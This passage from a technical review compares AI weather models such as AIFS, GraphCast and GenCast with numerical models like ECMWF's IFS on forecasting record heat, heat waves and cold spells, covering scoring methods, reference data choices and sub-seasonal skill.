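If the forecast is 1 °C below the record and the outcome is 1 °C above it, the score is 1. If the forecast is 1 °C above the record and the outcome is 1 °C below it, the score is 1 + 2 = 3. The ordinary squared error is 4 in both cases. A false alarm therefore adds three times as much to the score as an equally large miss. For heat, false alarms made up 86% of the total score of HRES, while misses made up nearly 60% of the totals for Aurora and Pangu-Weather.

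This asymmetry arises because the score is designed to favour forecasts of the average outcome. It therefore suits models trained on squared error, and it does not account for the practical harm caused by false alarms and misses. The top-ranked model could be a poor choice for an emergency service whose main concern is missed events.

The recalibrated score is designed to avoid favouring either type of model. For each place and lead time, it converts a model's single forecasts into the probabilities that best fit the outcomes, provided that a higher forecast never lowers the probability of high values. A model that is always 2 °C too cold is not penalised, because the conversion corrects the error. The score measures how much information the forecasts contain. This can be more than a user could extract before the outcomes are known, because the conversion is fitted to the same outcomes it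 is scored on.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) had introduced this method a few months earlier, using 2020 forecasts of heavy rain as well as temperature, wind and pressure. GraphCast and FuXi forecasts contained the most information about extremes in most comparisons with HRES, and the ranking changed little as the thresholds rose to record levels.

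The October study also split the threshold-weighted squared error into one part for how well the forecasts identify when a record is more likely and another for their systematic error. The models were similar on the first part, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. Most of the differences came from systematic error, which grew sharply with lead time for HRES. The models therefore differed mainly in how often they forecast a record, an error that post-processing can often correct.

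The study covers one year, three AI models and one numerical model. Biegert and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat neighbouring places and successive dates as independent. They also do not settle whether any score is fully suitable for single forecasts of extremes.

### Comparing ensembles with ensembles

Scoring ensembles avoids comparing a forecast of the average with a forecast of one possible outcome. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two of Google's AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's 50-member IFS ensemble. They computed fair scores for forecasts started at midnight UTC in 2022, with lead times of 12 hours to five days.

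For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% lower than the IFS's, and GenCast's was 21% lower. A standard statistical correction improved the IFS's score by 14%, closing only part of the gap. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of observed records were hotter than every IFS ensemble member, compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles. The corrected IFS did as well as the AI models on this measure, but partly because it forecast records too often.

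These results contradict Zhang and colleagues' expectation that AI ensembles would also do worse on records. They do not show that AI models can handle weather outside their training data, because a local record may resemble past weather elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues claim only that any weakness in handling unfamiliar weather did not make the AI forecasts of record heat worse than those of the IFS.

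The two October studies also seem to disagree about the numerical model. HRES forecast too many heat records, but records occurred about 1.5 times as often as the IFS ensemble forecast. Different definitions of a record may explain part of this. Biegert and colleagues used one record per month for all times of day, which mostly captures daytime heat. Wessel and colleagues set a separate record for each hour, so unusually warm nights count too. The IFS ensemble was much better calibrated by day than by night.

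#### The reference can reverse the ranking

ERA5 and the fields from which HRES starts its forecasts often contain different records. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues found about 623,000 heat records in ERA5 and 796,000 in the HRES fields, but only 317,000 in both. Their main results use the HRES fields, on which both AI models were partly trained. When the forecasts were scored against ERA5, the IFS had a better Brier score than the AI models for records three days ahead, but a worse one at three and a half days, when it is daytime over most land.

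Measured against observations from 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% lower than the IFS's at three days and 19% lower at three and a half. GenCast's was 7% and 16% lower at the same lead times. The AI advantage on record heat therefore holds up against measurements, but it is smaller than in the main results.

The reference matters just as much for the earlier finding in favour of HRES. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues rescored the 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid in *Beyond the record* (2026). The table gives the typical error (root mean square, in °C) of forecasts made two days ahead for the same heat records.

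| Data used to measure the error | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| HRES starting fields | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |

Each type of model did best against the data it starts from. Zhang and colleagues scored each model against its own reference in their main comparison, and doing that here also puts HRES ahead. They also ran two AI models from operational starting data and scored them against the HRES fields, and HRES still did better. For wind records, HRES had the smallest errors whichever reference Van Velthoven and colleagues used, so that part of the original result is more robust.

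They also cast doubt on whether errors that grow with the size of the record are evidence of an upper limit, though such a limit may still exist. Even an ideal forecast of the average will be too low on occasions chosen because the outcome was high, and the shortfall grows as the threshold for choosing them rises. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecast is on average 1.4 standard deviations too low for the highest 5% of outcomes, and 2.2 too low for outcomes more than three standard deviations above normal. The effect should be much weaker for forecasts two days ahead, when most of the variation in temperature is predictable.

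#### Where the better scores come from

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the IFS ensemble on forecasts, made two to ten days ahead, of records set in 2022. With ERA5 as the reference, all four had a lower (better) threshold-weighted CRPS for heat, by 18–34% at two days but only 2–10% at ten. For wind, three of the AI ensembles were better than the IFS at the record threshold, and the smallest, GenCast-mini, was worse.

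Much of the gain for heat came from occasions when no record occurred. These accounted for about 99% of the improvement for WeatherNext 2 at two days, and 54–58% for the other three models. Giving a record low odds when none occurs is part of good forecasting and reduces false alarms. But WeatherNext 2 hardly improved warning of the records that did occur in this test, and people who read that a model is "20% better on record heat" will probably assume that it gave better warning of them.

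At ten days, the advantage of the AI ensembles rose to 26–46% for heat that beat the old record by more than two standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much that calendar month's maximum varies from year to year at the same place. The 26–46% range is based on only 28 combinations of place and time, some of which may belong to the same heat wave. At two days, the IFS forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5. Because the record thresholds come from ERA5, a difference between its climate and that of the IFS could explain part of that excess.

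### Applying this to weeks three and four

The argument against scoring only the extremes is stronger at longer lead times, because the predictable signal is weaker. The reference data and how often a model forecasts extremes also matter at these lead times. FuXi-S2S and AIFS-SUBS produce ensembles, so researchers can score their probabilities directly. Comparing the average forecast probability of an extreme with its observed frequency would show whether a model produces far too few or far too many extremes. Even a perfect match would not show that the individual forecasts are accurate, because errors on different dates can cancel.

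These rankings cannot be applied to forecasts two to six weeks ahead. None of the studies of record-breaking events goes beyond ten days, and they score temperatures at particular hours, whereas sub-seasonal forecasts usually give weekly averages. The AI models' advantage on record heat also shrank with lead time in both ensemble studies. In the study by Wessel and colleagues, it fell from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at five days for heat in the top 1%.

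The baseline also has to change, from the IFS to climatology. The ensemble studies measure improvement over the IFS, which is reasonable a few days ahead, when the IFS is far better than climatology. By week three, the IFS may no longer beat climatology. If it has a Brier skill score (BSS) of −0.05 for some extreme, an AI model with a Brier score 3% lower still has a BSS of about −0.02, which is worse than forecasting the climatological odds.

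## Heat waves

The most detailed comparison of AI and numerical forecasts of heat beyond ten days covers days 10 to 15, at the edge of the sub-seasonal range. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models and three numerical ones on six large heat events. Several of the AI models had smaller average errors than the IFS, but the IFS correctly forecast more of the extreme heat than any of them.

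### Six heat events at 10 to 15 days

The events were the 2021 "heat dome" over western North America, 2022 heat waves in Europe and in India and Pakistan, a 2023 heat wave in Southeast Asia, and two in 2024, in Africa and Latin America. None of the AI models had trained on data from after 2020. For several times of day throughout each event, Decancq and colleagues collected forecasts made 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 days earlier. They used one forecast from each model instead of an ensemble. Each forecast was a single run, except ArchesWeather's, which was the average of four separately trained versions.

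Heat counted as extreme when the temperature was at least two standard deviations above the 1990–2019 average for that place, date and time of day. If temperatures follow a bell curve, this should happen about 2.3% of the time. During these events, nearly 5% of the world's land was that hot at any one time.

The table gives results for day 10 and day 15. Errors are root mean square errors. "Caught" is the recall, or the share of the area of extreme heat that a model forecast at the right place and time.

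| Model | Error over all land (°C) | Error where extreme heat occurred (°C) | Extreme heat caught | Extreme area forecast, relative to observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | 3.5 → 4.3 | 3.5 → 4.7 | 17.7% → 11.2% | 64% → 66% |
| FuXi | 3.1 → 3.5 | 3.6 → 5.0 | 12.7% → 4.0% | 47% → 24% |
| ArchesWeather | 3.1 → 3.6 | 3.8 → 5.5 | 8.8% → 1.2% | 26% → 5% |
| Aurora | 3.4 → 4.4 | 4.0 → 4.9 | 5.7% → 9.7% | 20% → 75% |
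| GraphCast | 3.6 → 4.5 | 4.2 → 5.5 | 7.0% → 2.5% | 23% → 15% |
| Pangu-Weather | 3.8 → 4.6 | 4.3 → 5.6 | 12.3% → 5.3% | 56% → 50% |
| IFS (ECMWF) | 3.8 → 4.6 | 4.4 → 5.4 | 23.3% → 14.0% | 84% → 80% |
| CMA (China) | 4.0 → 4.5 | 4.5 → 4.5 | 28.7% → 23.8% | 113% → 113% |
| NCEP (United States) | 4.2 → 4.8 | 4.2 → 5.0 | 36.7% → 26.7% | 139% → 139% |
| Climatology | 3.6 | 7.0 → 6.9 | 0% | 0% |

FuXi and ArchesWeather had the smallest errors over all land and were the only models whose average error over the six lead times was smaller than climatology's. This was largely because their forecasts stayed close to climatology, and by day 15 they predicted almost none of the extreme heat that occurred. The effect of blurring is unusually clear in FuXi because it switches to a separately trained network after day 10. The area of extreme heat in its forecasts shrank by 39% from day 10 to day 11.

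#### How AIFS had smaller errors but caught less heat

AIFS kept much more realistic detail than FuXi. Averaged over the six lead times, it also had the smallest error where and when extreme heat occurred. But the IFS correctly predicted more of that heat at every lead time.

Both results are possible because the error depends on how far a forecast is from the outcome, while recall depends only on whether the forecast reaches the threshold for extreme heat. Suppose ten places are all 8 °C above normal, and heat counts as extreme from 7 °C above normal. A model that forecasts 5 °C above normal everywhere has an error of 3 °C and catches none of the extreme heat. Another model that forecasts 8 °C above normal in three places and 2 °C in the other seven has an error of 5 °C but catches 30% of the extreme heat.

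When AIFS did forecast extreme heat, it was right about as often as the IFS. At day 10, 27.7% of the area that AIFS forecast to be extremely hot turned out that way, compared with 27.2% for the IFS. At day 15, the figures were 17.5% and 17.3%. This share is called precision, and it is linked to recall by a simple identity:

recall = precision × (extreme area forecast / extreme area observed)

For day 10, this gives a recall of 27.7% × 0.64 = 18% for AIFS and 27.2% × 0.84 = 23% for the IFS. The gap in recall therefore comes from how often each model forecasts extreme heat. Lowering the threshold for AIFS until it warned as often as the IFS would raise its recall, but the extra warnings would probably be less accurate. A comparison at equal warning rates would show whether the IFS is better at identifying where the heat will be.

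The small error of AIFS during extreme heat was calculated only from cases where the heat occurred. Selecting cases this way favours forecasts that exaggerate extremes and makes climatology look poor. AIFS forecast too little extreme heat, so it did not benefit from exaggeration, but its large improvement over climatology is partly a result of the selection.

#### The hot bias of the American model

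The model from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) correctly forecast more extreme heat than the other models at every lead time, but it also forecast nearly 40% more than occurred. A model that predicts extreme heat too often will catch more heat waves even if it is no better at predicting when they will happen.

Debiasing would normally remove much of this excess, but Decancq and colleagues measured every model's anomalies from ERA5's climatology because the models' own climatologies were not readily available. They scored each numerical model against its own starting fields and the AI models against ERA5. NCEP's starting fields contained 16% more extreme heat than ERA5, so the amount of extreme heat to forecast differed between models.

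The equitable threat score partly corrects for the bias by counting false alarms and subtracting the hits expected by chance. On a scale where 100 is perfect, NCEP's model scored 14.7 at day 10, the IFS 11.7 and AIFS 10.5. NCEP's lead is smaller on this score than on recall. A model can still score higher by warning more often, so it is unclear how much of the lead is skill.

#### What a forecaster could use

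Even the better models missed most of the extreme heat. At day 15, a forecast that repeated the temperatures from the day it was issued would have caught 10.7% of it, almost as much as AIFS. The warnings from AIFS were more accurate. Extreme heat occurred in 17.5% of the area they covered, compared with 11.2% for the repeated temperatures.

A forecast of extreme heat about two weeks ahead is more useful as a sign of above-average temperatures than as a prediction of extreme heat. When AIFS forecast extreme heat at day 15, the temperature was above average 78% of the time and at least one standard deviation above average 48% of the time.

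Recall also varied a lot between events, with a standard deviation of 6 to 10 percentage points for AIFS and the IFS. Six events are too few to measure the gap between the two models precisely, and a single event can be misleading. For example, GraphCast predicted only about 3% of extreme heat worldwide at day 14, but at that lead time it predicted the 2021 heat in Vancouver better than any other model in the test.

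### Operational forecasts for the summer of 2026

The IFS run in that test is only one member of the ensemble that forecasters use. The summer of 2026 shows how the full ensemble performs several weeks ahead. That summer was western Europe's warmest on record, and June was more than 3 °C above the 1991–2020 average, according to Euronews' *Western Europe recorded hottest June as heatwaves surge, EU's climate monitor says* (2026).

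ECMWF's *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to August 2026* (2026) compares the season's weekly temperatures over most of France with sub-seasonal forecasts made one to six weeks ahead. Four heat waves stand out, in the weeks beginning 25 May, 22 June, 6 July and 10 August. The week-two forecasts correctly timed the first three but missed the fourth. They also missed a cold spell in early May and the cooler break between the May and June heat waves.

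Even these successes came in ECMWF's week two, days 8 to 14, which ordinary forecasts also cover. From week three onwards, the forecasts became warmer as the summer went on but gave little indication of which weeks would be hottest. ECMWF suggests that the forecasts may have become warmer because they started from increasingly dry soil, but it has not yet run the experiments needed to confirm this.

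Over the season, the high pressure that accompanied the heat was centred over Great Britain and Ireland, and the week-two forecasts placed it there. The forecasts for weeks three and six placed it over southern and central Europe, where their temperatures were warmest. Warm air expands, which raises the height of the pressure surfaces above it. The high pressure in the longer forecasts may therefore have resulted from the predicted warmth, rather than showing that the model had predicted the weather pattern behind the heat.

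These charts show only the ensemble average, not the probability of an extreme week, though a large rise in that probability would usually raise the average too. Forecasts for the summer of 2022 followed a similar pattern. ECMWF found that forecasts at all lead times predicted a warm summer, but only the week-one and week-two forecasts captured its rises and falls in temperature. The week-three forecasts showed some of these changes too late.

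Linus Magnusson of ECMWF quantifies this loss of detail in *Prediction of Hot and cold extremes* (2026). Over a year, the correlation between forecast and observed weekly temperatures in western Europe was 0.71 in week two of the forecast, 0.33 in week three and −0.08 in week four. A year has only 52 separate weeks, so the week-four figure is indistinguishable from zero and the week-three figure is uncertain.

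These correlations limit how confident a heat wave forecast can be. Suppose forecasts and outcomes follow bell curves, and the forecast warm signal is so strong that only about one forecast in 40 would exceed it. The chance of a week in the hottest tenth is then about 58% in week two but only about 25% in week three. A forecaster who issued heat warnings only when the chance exceeded 50% would almost never issue one three weeks ahead.

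### AIFS and the IFS in the May 2026 heat wave

ECMWF's published evaluations of the 2026 heat waves compare AI forecasts with the numerical model only in the medium range, up to about 15 days ahead. The comparisons for weeks one to six over France use the numerical sub-seasonal forecasts. ECMWF was still developing a sub-seasonal AIFS system that summer (Magnusson, 2026, *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to July 2026*).

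The May heat wave brought 35.1 °C to Kew Gardens in London, breaking the UK's previous May record by more than 2 °C. The average temperature around Heathrow airport over 24–26 May was more than four standard deviations above normal. The forecasts developed as follows:

| Time before the event | Forecasts for the London area |
|---|---|
| Sub-seasonal range | no useful signal in ECMWF's forecasts |
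| About 12 to 15 days | first warmer-than-normal signal in both the IFS and AIFS ensembles |
| 5 to 8 days | stronger signal in the AIFS ensemble |
| Last few days | AIFS warmer than the IFS and closer to the observed temperature |

ECMWF's summary of the event puts the start of the signal about 12 days ahead, while Magnusson finds a signal in both ensembles as early as 15 days ahead. The comparison gave a similar result for the June heat wave at Angers in western France, where AIFS again showed the stronger signal 5 to 8 days ahead.

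Magnusson leaves open whether AIFS predicted the weather pattern better or simply produces higher surface temperatures in the same pattern. Averaged over May to July, two-day forecasts from the IFS were too cold over France at midday, more so than those from AIFS. Over Germany, AIFS had the larger error and was too warm. A local difference like this could make AIFS look better in a French heat wave without helping it predict when the heat would come.

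For years, the IFS has underestimated the highest temperatures in heat waves, and ECMWF has found no clear cause. The temperature observed in London on 19 July 2022 was higher than in any member of the IFS ensemble forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead, according to *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. At the same lead times, AI ensembles gave a temperature that high a substantial probability.

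AIFS cannot yet replace the IFS for heat warnings. It produces output only every six hours, which is too infrequent to estimate daily maximum and minimum temperatures, so ECMWF compared midday temperatures instead. It also lacks the reforecasts that ECMWF needs to express a forecast relative to the model's own climatology. ECMWF is working on hourly output and on a hybrid ensemble that steers the IFS towards the large-scale patterns that AIFS predicts.

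### Models trained specifically on heat

None of the models that Decancq and colleagues tested was trained specifically to forecast extreme heat. Lopez-Gomez, McGovern and colleagues had tried this before most of those models existed. Their 2023 paper, *Global Extreme Heat Forecasting Using Neural Weather Models*, described neural networks that predicted daily temperatures for the next 28 days all at once, on a grid of about 200 km.

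They changed the quantity that training minimises. Let *ŷ* be the forecast and *y* the observed temperature anomaly, both in standard deviations. Instead of the squared error (*ŷ* − *y*)², one network, HeatNet, minimised:

(e^*ŷ* − e^*y*)²

The exponential makes the loss much larger for errors on hot days. Forecasting 2 when the outcome is 3 gives a loss of about 161, while forecasting 0 when the outcome is 1 gives a loss of about 3. The ordinary squared error is 1 in both cases. The extra weight on hot days also gave HeatNet a warm bias. A second network, ExtNet, avoided most of that bias by penalising errors on very cold days in the same way.

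The method reduced blurring. Fourteen days ahead, ExtNet forecast anomalies in the top 5% about 4.5 times as often as a network trained on squared error, though still 25% less often than the average of ECMWF's ensemble. Lopez-Gomez and colleagues tested the networks on land in the summers of 2017–2021, against real-time ECMWF forecasts:

- After week two, the networks trained on extremes had smaller errors on hot days than ECMWF's forecasts, once the researchers had removed each model's average bias.
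- At identifying days in the hottest quarter, they were slightly better than ECMWF beyond ten days.
- At identifying days in the hottest 5%, they were no better than ECMWF at any range.

As in the test by Decancq and colleagues, smaller errors did not mean better detection of the most extreme heat. Lopez-Gomez and colleagues used only ECMWF's control run and ensemble average, so they did not test the full ensemble's probabilities. In one of their examples, a forecast made 15 days before a hot day in June 2017, the ensemble average was close to normal over most of western Europe, but about 10 of the 50 members predicted warmth over France and Spain.

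Simpler methods gave similar results. In *Subseasonal Prediction of Central European Summer Heatwaves* (2023), Weirich-Benet, Pyrina and colleagues predicted weekly temperatures in central Europe from seven inputs, including soil moisture, rainfall and sea surface temperature. They used a linear model and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and tested both on data from 2010–2018.

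The correlation between forecast and observed temperature fell from 0.48 at one week to 0.09 at six weeks for the linear model, and from 0.43 to 0.16 for the random forest. From week three (days 15 to 21), both models had smaller errors than the average of ECMWF's reforecasts, but they were only about as accurate as climatology, and the ECMWF average was less accurate than climatology.

Weirich-Benet and colleagues also issued yes-or-no forecasts of heat waves, defined as weeks with temperatures more than 1.5 standard deviations above normal. At least one of the two statistical models gave useful forecasts at one, four and five weeks, but neither did at two or three. Real skill should not disappear at two weeks and return at four, so this pattern is more likely due to the small number of heat waves in nine summers. ECMWF's reforecasts had only 11 members, which also lowers their probability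 scores, as explained earlier.

A more recent system, DeepMet, forecasts daily maximum and minimum temperatures for the continental United States. *AI-Enhanced Subseasonal Forecasting of Extreme Temperature Risks* reports that DeepMet's errors in temperature, humidity and wind were 20–60% smaller than ECMWF's, and that it detected extreme heat and cold more than 40% better. KeAi's *AI Breakthrough Boosts Long-Range Weather Forecasting Accuracy* (2026) announced the study's publication in January 2026.

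Those gains are too large to take as a measure of how much better DeepMet predicts heat waves. A well-calibrated forecast whose correlation with the outcome is *r* has an error √(1 − *r*²) times that of climatology. An error 20% smaller than climatology's requires a correlation of 0.6, far above ECMWF's 0.33 for western Europe in week three. Much of the improvement could come from removing local biases or from comparing DeepMet with a single run. A realistic run with no skill has an error about 1.4 times that of climatology, so replacing it with climatology would cut the error by 29% with no gain in skill.

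### AI ensembles at weeks three and four

A direct test would compare AI and numerical ensembles on the probability of a hot week, with equal numbers of members and every week included. The Ghent University group behind the 10-to-15-day study proposed a similar test in a conference abstract, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting of Heat Extremes* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2025). The plan was to test probabilistic AI models on heat waves across all continents, from two weeks to two months ahead. The group's 2026 paper left ensembles out because the models were hard to access and needed too much computing.

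The comparisons that reach week four mostly cover temperature in general. *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026) compares the AI models GraphCast and FourCastNetV2 with ACCESS-S2, the Australian weather service's numerical system. The AI models were slightly better in week one, but the average of the ACCESS-S2 ensemble was best in weeks three and four. Averaging many runs removes unpredictable detail that a single AI run keeps, so the result does not show how an AI ensemble would have done.

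AIFS-SUBS is such an ensemble. ECMWF found that it scored slightly better than the IFS at weeks three and four in the AI Weather Quest. But that score covers temperature, rain and pressure in all weeks, whether or not there was a heat wave, so it is little evidence of how well AIFS-SUBS forecasts them.

Guan and colleagues scored week-three forecasts of extreme heat worldwide, but these were numerical forecasts corrected by machine learning. Developers of stand-alone AI models have also reported skill on heat waves at this range, in a comparison of 51 AI members with 11 from ECMWF. Researchers would need to repeat that comparison with fair scores, which adjust for ensemble size, or with ECMWF's full operational ensemble to find out whether an AI ensemble gives better heat warnings than the IFS at weeks three and four.

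## Cold spells

Sudden stratospheric warmings, a source of predictability in winter, matter most for forecasts of cold spells. They can improve a model's forecasts only if the model represents them realistically, and they do not always affect surface weather.

### How a disturbed polar vortex leads to cold weather

The stratospheric polar vortex forms each autumn because the Arctic cools much more than lower latitudes once the sun stops rising there. The temperature difference drives strong westerly winds, which keep the coldest air near the pole. Meteorologists track the vortex by the average west-to-east wind around the 60th parallel, about 30 km up. This wind normally blows at about 29 metres per second on 11 November, according to *Ungewöhnlich frühe Störung des Polarwirbels*, a set of expert statements by Langematz, Köhler and colleagues (2026).

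Very large waves in the lower atmosphere can spread upward and disturb this flow. The air over the pole then warms sharply and the wind slows. If the average wind turns easterly, the event is called a major sudden stratospheric warming. The vortex may move away from the pole or split in two. Over the following weeks, the disturbance can spread down and weaken the westerly winds near the ground. In northern Europe those winds bring mild air from the Atlantic, so when they weaken, cold air from the Arctic or Siberia can move in more easily.

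The delay helps forecasters because a forecast that starts just after a stratospheric warming already includes the disturbed polar vortex, while much of the effect on the surface is still to come.

Such opportunities are rare. ECMWF's simulations produce a warming about once every two winters, and ECMWF looked for surface effects 10 to 35 days after each one, a period that covers about one winter week in seven. Only about half of the simulated warmings strongly affected the surface, so even a model that handled every warming well would gain little in its average winter score.

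### Stratospheric warmings in AIFS-SUBS

ECMWF counted 112 warmings in its AIFS-SUBS reforecasts and 98 in those from the IFS. The counts cover 27 days of each of 750 simulated forecasts per model, which adds up to about 225 winters per model. The rates are therefore 0.50 and 0.44 warmings per winter, a difference small enough to be chance. The real atmosphere had four warmings in the five test years. At a rate of one every two winters, four or more would occur in about a quarter of five-year periods.

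ECMWF found that, on average, northern Europe was cold and dry after the simulated warmings and southern Europe was warm and wet, much as in the IFS and broadly as in observations. AIFS-SUBS has therefore learned the link between the stratosphere and the surface.

There is little sign so far that better forecasts of the stratosphere greatly improve forecasts at the surface. Schlör, Tietsche and colleagues (2025) reported in *AIFS-S2S* that adding levels high in the stratosphere to an earlier version of the model allowed it to predict warmings there but had little effect on surface variables. This fits the small winter gain that ECMWF found for the later model.

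### The warming of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, the wind around the polar vortex reversed, earlier in the season than ever recorded. Records going back to the 1950s contain only three other November stratospheric warmings, all on 28 November, according to Muser Press' *Polar vortex faltering weeks earlier than ever recorded* (2026), an AFP report. ECMWF reports that AIFS-SUBS predicted the event 17 days ahead in 45 ensemble members, a little beyond the usual limit of one to two weeks.

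The caption for this result omits the ensemble size, so the forecast probability is unclear. ECMWF and other researchers have run AIFS-SUBS with different numbers of members, and the related medium-range model has 51, according to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* (2026).

| Possible ensemble size | Where that size occurs | Share represented by 45 members |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | ECMWF's medium-range AI ensemble | 88% |
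| 100 | AIFS-SUBS in the tests by Guan and colleagues | 45% |
| 200 | AIFS-SUBS in the real-time competition | 23% |

Even 23% would be a strong signal for an event that had never happened so early in the season. To judge it properly, we would need to know how often AIFS-SUBS predicts an early November warming in other years.

The caption also gives no IFS result for the same start date. The nearest comparison is from three days later, in Netweather's *Chance of a record-early Sudden Stratospheric Warming in early November*, a post on a British forecasting site. On 27 October, 86% of the runs in ECMWF's numerical ensemble showed a major warming within two weeks, compared with 61% in the American ensemble and 35% in AIFS. The AIFS figure is probably for the medium-range ensemble, not AIFS-SUBS. These figures do not show which ECMWF model predicted the event earlier, because the AIFS-SUBS forecast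 started on a different date.

The timing also affects whether a forecast counts as correct. ECMWF's numerical ensemble placed the reversal around 6 November, about four days before ECMWF dates the event. The wind did come close to zero around 6 November, so an ensemble member that reversed it then had the wrong date but was nearly right about the state of the vortex.

Experts disagreed about what the warming would mean for the weather. Judah Cohen, a climatologist at MIT, told AFP that such warmings increase the chance of cold outbreaks in the United States, Europe and East Asia. Ulrike Langematz of the Free University of Berlin argued that early warmings are weaker and shorter than those in late winter and have less effect on the weather below. Britain's Met Office pointed out that the air over Siberia and the Arctic was not yet as cold as it would be later in the season, which could make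 any outbreak less severe.

Netweather's *Weather models confirm earliest Sudden Stratospheric Warming on record* reported that forecasts showed the polar vortex moving off the pole without splitting, and that the surface takes one to two weeks longer to respond to this than to a split. By 29 November, AIFS-SUBS forecasts favoured a mild Christmas week in most of Europe. Predicting the warming 17 days ahead was an achievement, but that forecast would not have justified a warning of severe cold at the surface.

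### An early failure of machine learning

In a 2021 study, machine-learning forecasts did worst during cold spells. *Learning and Dynamical Models for Sub-seasonal Climate Forecasting* (He, Li and colleagues) compared four machine-learning methods with two American numerical models at predicting average temperatures over the western United States for days 15 to 28.

The machine-learning methods were better on average, but their forecasts stayed close to normal. The numerical models predicted larger departures from normal, so they made some large errors but could also be more accurate than the machine-learning methods. Most of the bad machine-learning forecasts came during extreme events, such as cold waves linked to the polar vortex. He and colleagues attributed the failures to a shortage of similar events in the training data. Most of the methods used an index of the vortex winds as an input,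 so information about the vortex was not enough to prevent the failures.

These methods predicted temperature directly from a limited set of inputs and are much simpler than today's AI forecast models, so the result is weak evidence about AIFS-SUBS. He and colleagues also found that adding the numerical models' forecasts to the inputs improved the results. MicroDuet, which produced the best-known recent success in forecasting a cold outbreak, takes a similar approach.

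### The eastern United States in December 2025

Guan and colleagues entered the AI Weather Quest under the name MicroDuet. Their temperature forecasts average two versions of ECMWF's numerical ensemble, one corrected by PBC alone and the other by PoET and then PBC. On 20 November 2025 they submitted a forecast for days 26 to 32 (15 to 21 December) that pointed to cold in the eastern United States.

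Guan and colleagues write that this forecast anticipated a mid-December cold outbreak that the debiased ECMWF forecast missed. They show the case on a map and give no probabilities for either system. The competition asks for the probability of each fifth of the climatology, so MicroDuet's entry gave the probability that a week would fall in the coldest 20%, which includes many weeks that are cold but not extreme.

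The missing probabilities matter because neither forecast was a simple yes or no. Suppose the chance of a week in the coldest fifth was 40% in MicroDuet's forecast and the normal 20% in debiased ECMWF's. A cold week would then be only weak evidence in MicroDuet's favour, because it was just twice as likely under that forecast. ECMWF's forecast would not have been strictly wrong, since weeks that cold occur 20% of the time even without any signal.

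#### What happened

The cold came in more than one wave. On 2 December, the NWS Weather Prediction Center wrote in its *Extended Forecast Discussion* (2025) that record cold was likely through 5 December from the Corn Belt to parts of the Mid-Atlantic. Davenport (2025), in *Arctic air is poised to return across the north and east*, then described another approaching Arctic outbreak, expected to be coldest on Saturday 13 December. A news report of 15 December, which Guan and colleagues cite as confirmation, described dangerous cold affecting more than 70 million people in the eastern United States.

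These dates fit the forecast only loosely, because the weekend of 13 and 14 December fell just before the week that MicroDuet's forecast covered. News reports of severe cold that weekend support the general warning of a cold mid-December, but they don't show that the week of 15 to 21 December was extreme on average. Judging the forecasts would require comparing that week's temperatures with both systems' probabilities.

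#### Where the signal may have come from

Both halves of MicroDuet start from ECMWF's ensemble, so the difference from debiased ECMWF must come from the corrections. It may come from Persistence++, which uses recent observed weather, or from PoET, which can use many variables from the numerical forecast. Guan and colleagues do not say which one raised the forecast probability of cold.

MIT News' *Decoding the Arctic to predict winter weather* credits machine learning combined with Arctic diagnostics that Cohen, a co-author of the PBC study, developed over decades. The published description of PBC lists no separate Arctic index among its inputs. A stratospheric warming occurred on 28 November 2025, eight days after MicroDuet's forecast. The forecast therefore could not have started from the reversed winds, although the vortex may already have been weakening.

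Other AI forecasts also predicted cold as the event came closer. On 1 December, Climate Impact Company's *U.S. Week 2-4 Forecasts Stay Cold North Although Less Intense* (2025) reported that all the AI forecasts it followed for the third week ahead were cold to very cold across most of the eastern half of the country, and much colder than those of the operational models. This suggests that the signal was not specific to MicroDuet, though forecasts made with similar data and methods can share errors.

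The forecast was public before the event, so its developers did not construct it afterwards, though they might not have highlighted it if it had failed. In MIT Civil and Environmental Engineering's *Decoding the Arctic to predict winter weather*, Cohen said the system could be a real step forward "if this level of performance holds across multiple seasons".

#### Cold weeks over nine years

The better evidence for PBC comes from forecasts for 2016–2024. Guan and colleagues scored forecasts of the probability that days 19 to 25 would rank among the coldest 5% of weeks, over land worldwide. ECMWF's forecasts had little or no skill, raw or debiased. By comparison, its debiased forecasts for the hottest 5% had a Brier skill score of 0.07. PBC made the forecasts of extreme cold more skilful than climatology, with similar improvements at a lead time one week longer.

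Some of that gain could come from the changing climate. If warming has reduced the frequency of such cold weeks from 5% to 3%, a forecast that always gave 3% would have a skill score of about 0.01 without identifying any cold week in advance. Scores for winters in particular regions, such as the eastern United States or northern Europe, would show more clearly how useful the correction is for cold warnings.

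### Northern Europe in January 2026

From 8 to 10 January 2026, temperatures in part of northern Europe averaged about 15 °C below normal. Magnusson used this cold spell to compare ECMWF's two medium-range ensembles, IFS and AIFS. For a point in northern Finland, Magnusson tracked each ensemble's average departure from normal and its spread as the event approached.

The comparison plots the two ensembles side by side but does not score them. The AIFS ensemble ends at 15 days, so only the numerical sub-seasonal forecast covers longer lead times. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about AI forecasts of cold three weeks ahead.

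In Magnusson's figures for the numerical model over a whole year, the correlation between forecast and observed weekly temperatures in northern Finland was 0.79 in week two, 0.35 in week three and −0.02 in week four, close to the figures for western Europe. By the same calculation as for heat waves, if a forecast showed a cold signal so strong that only one forecast in 40 exceeds it, the chance that the week would be among the coldest tenth would be about 69% in week two but only 27% in week three.

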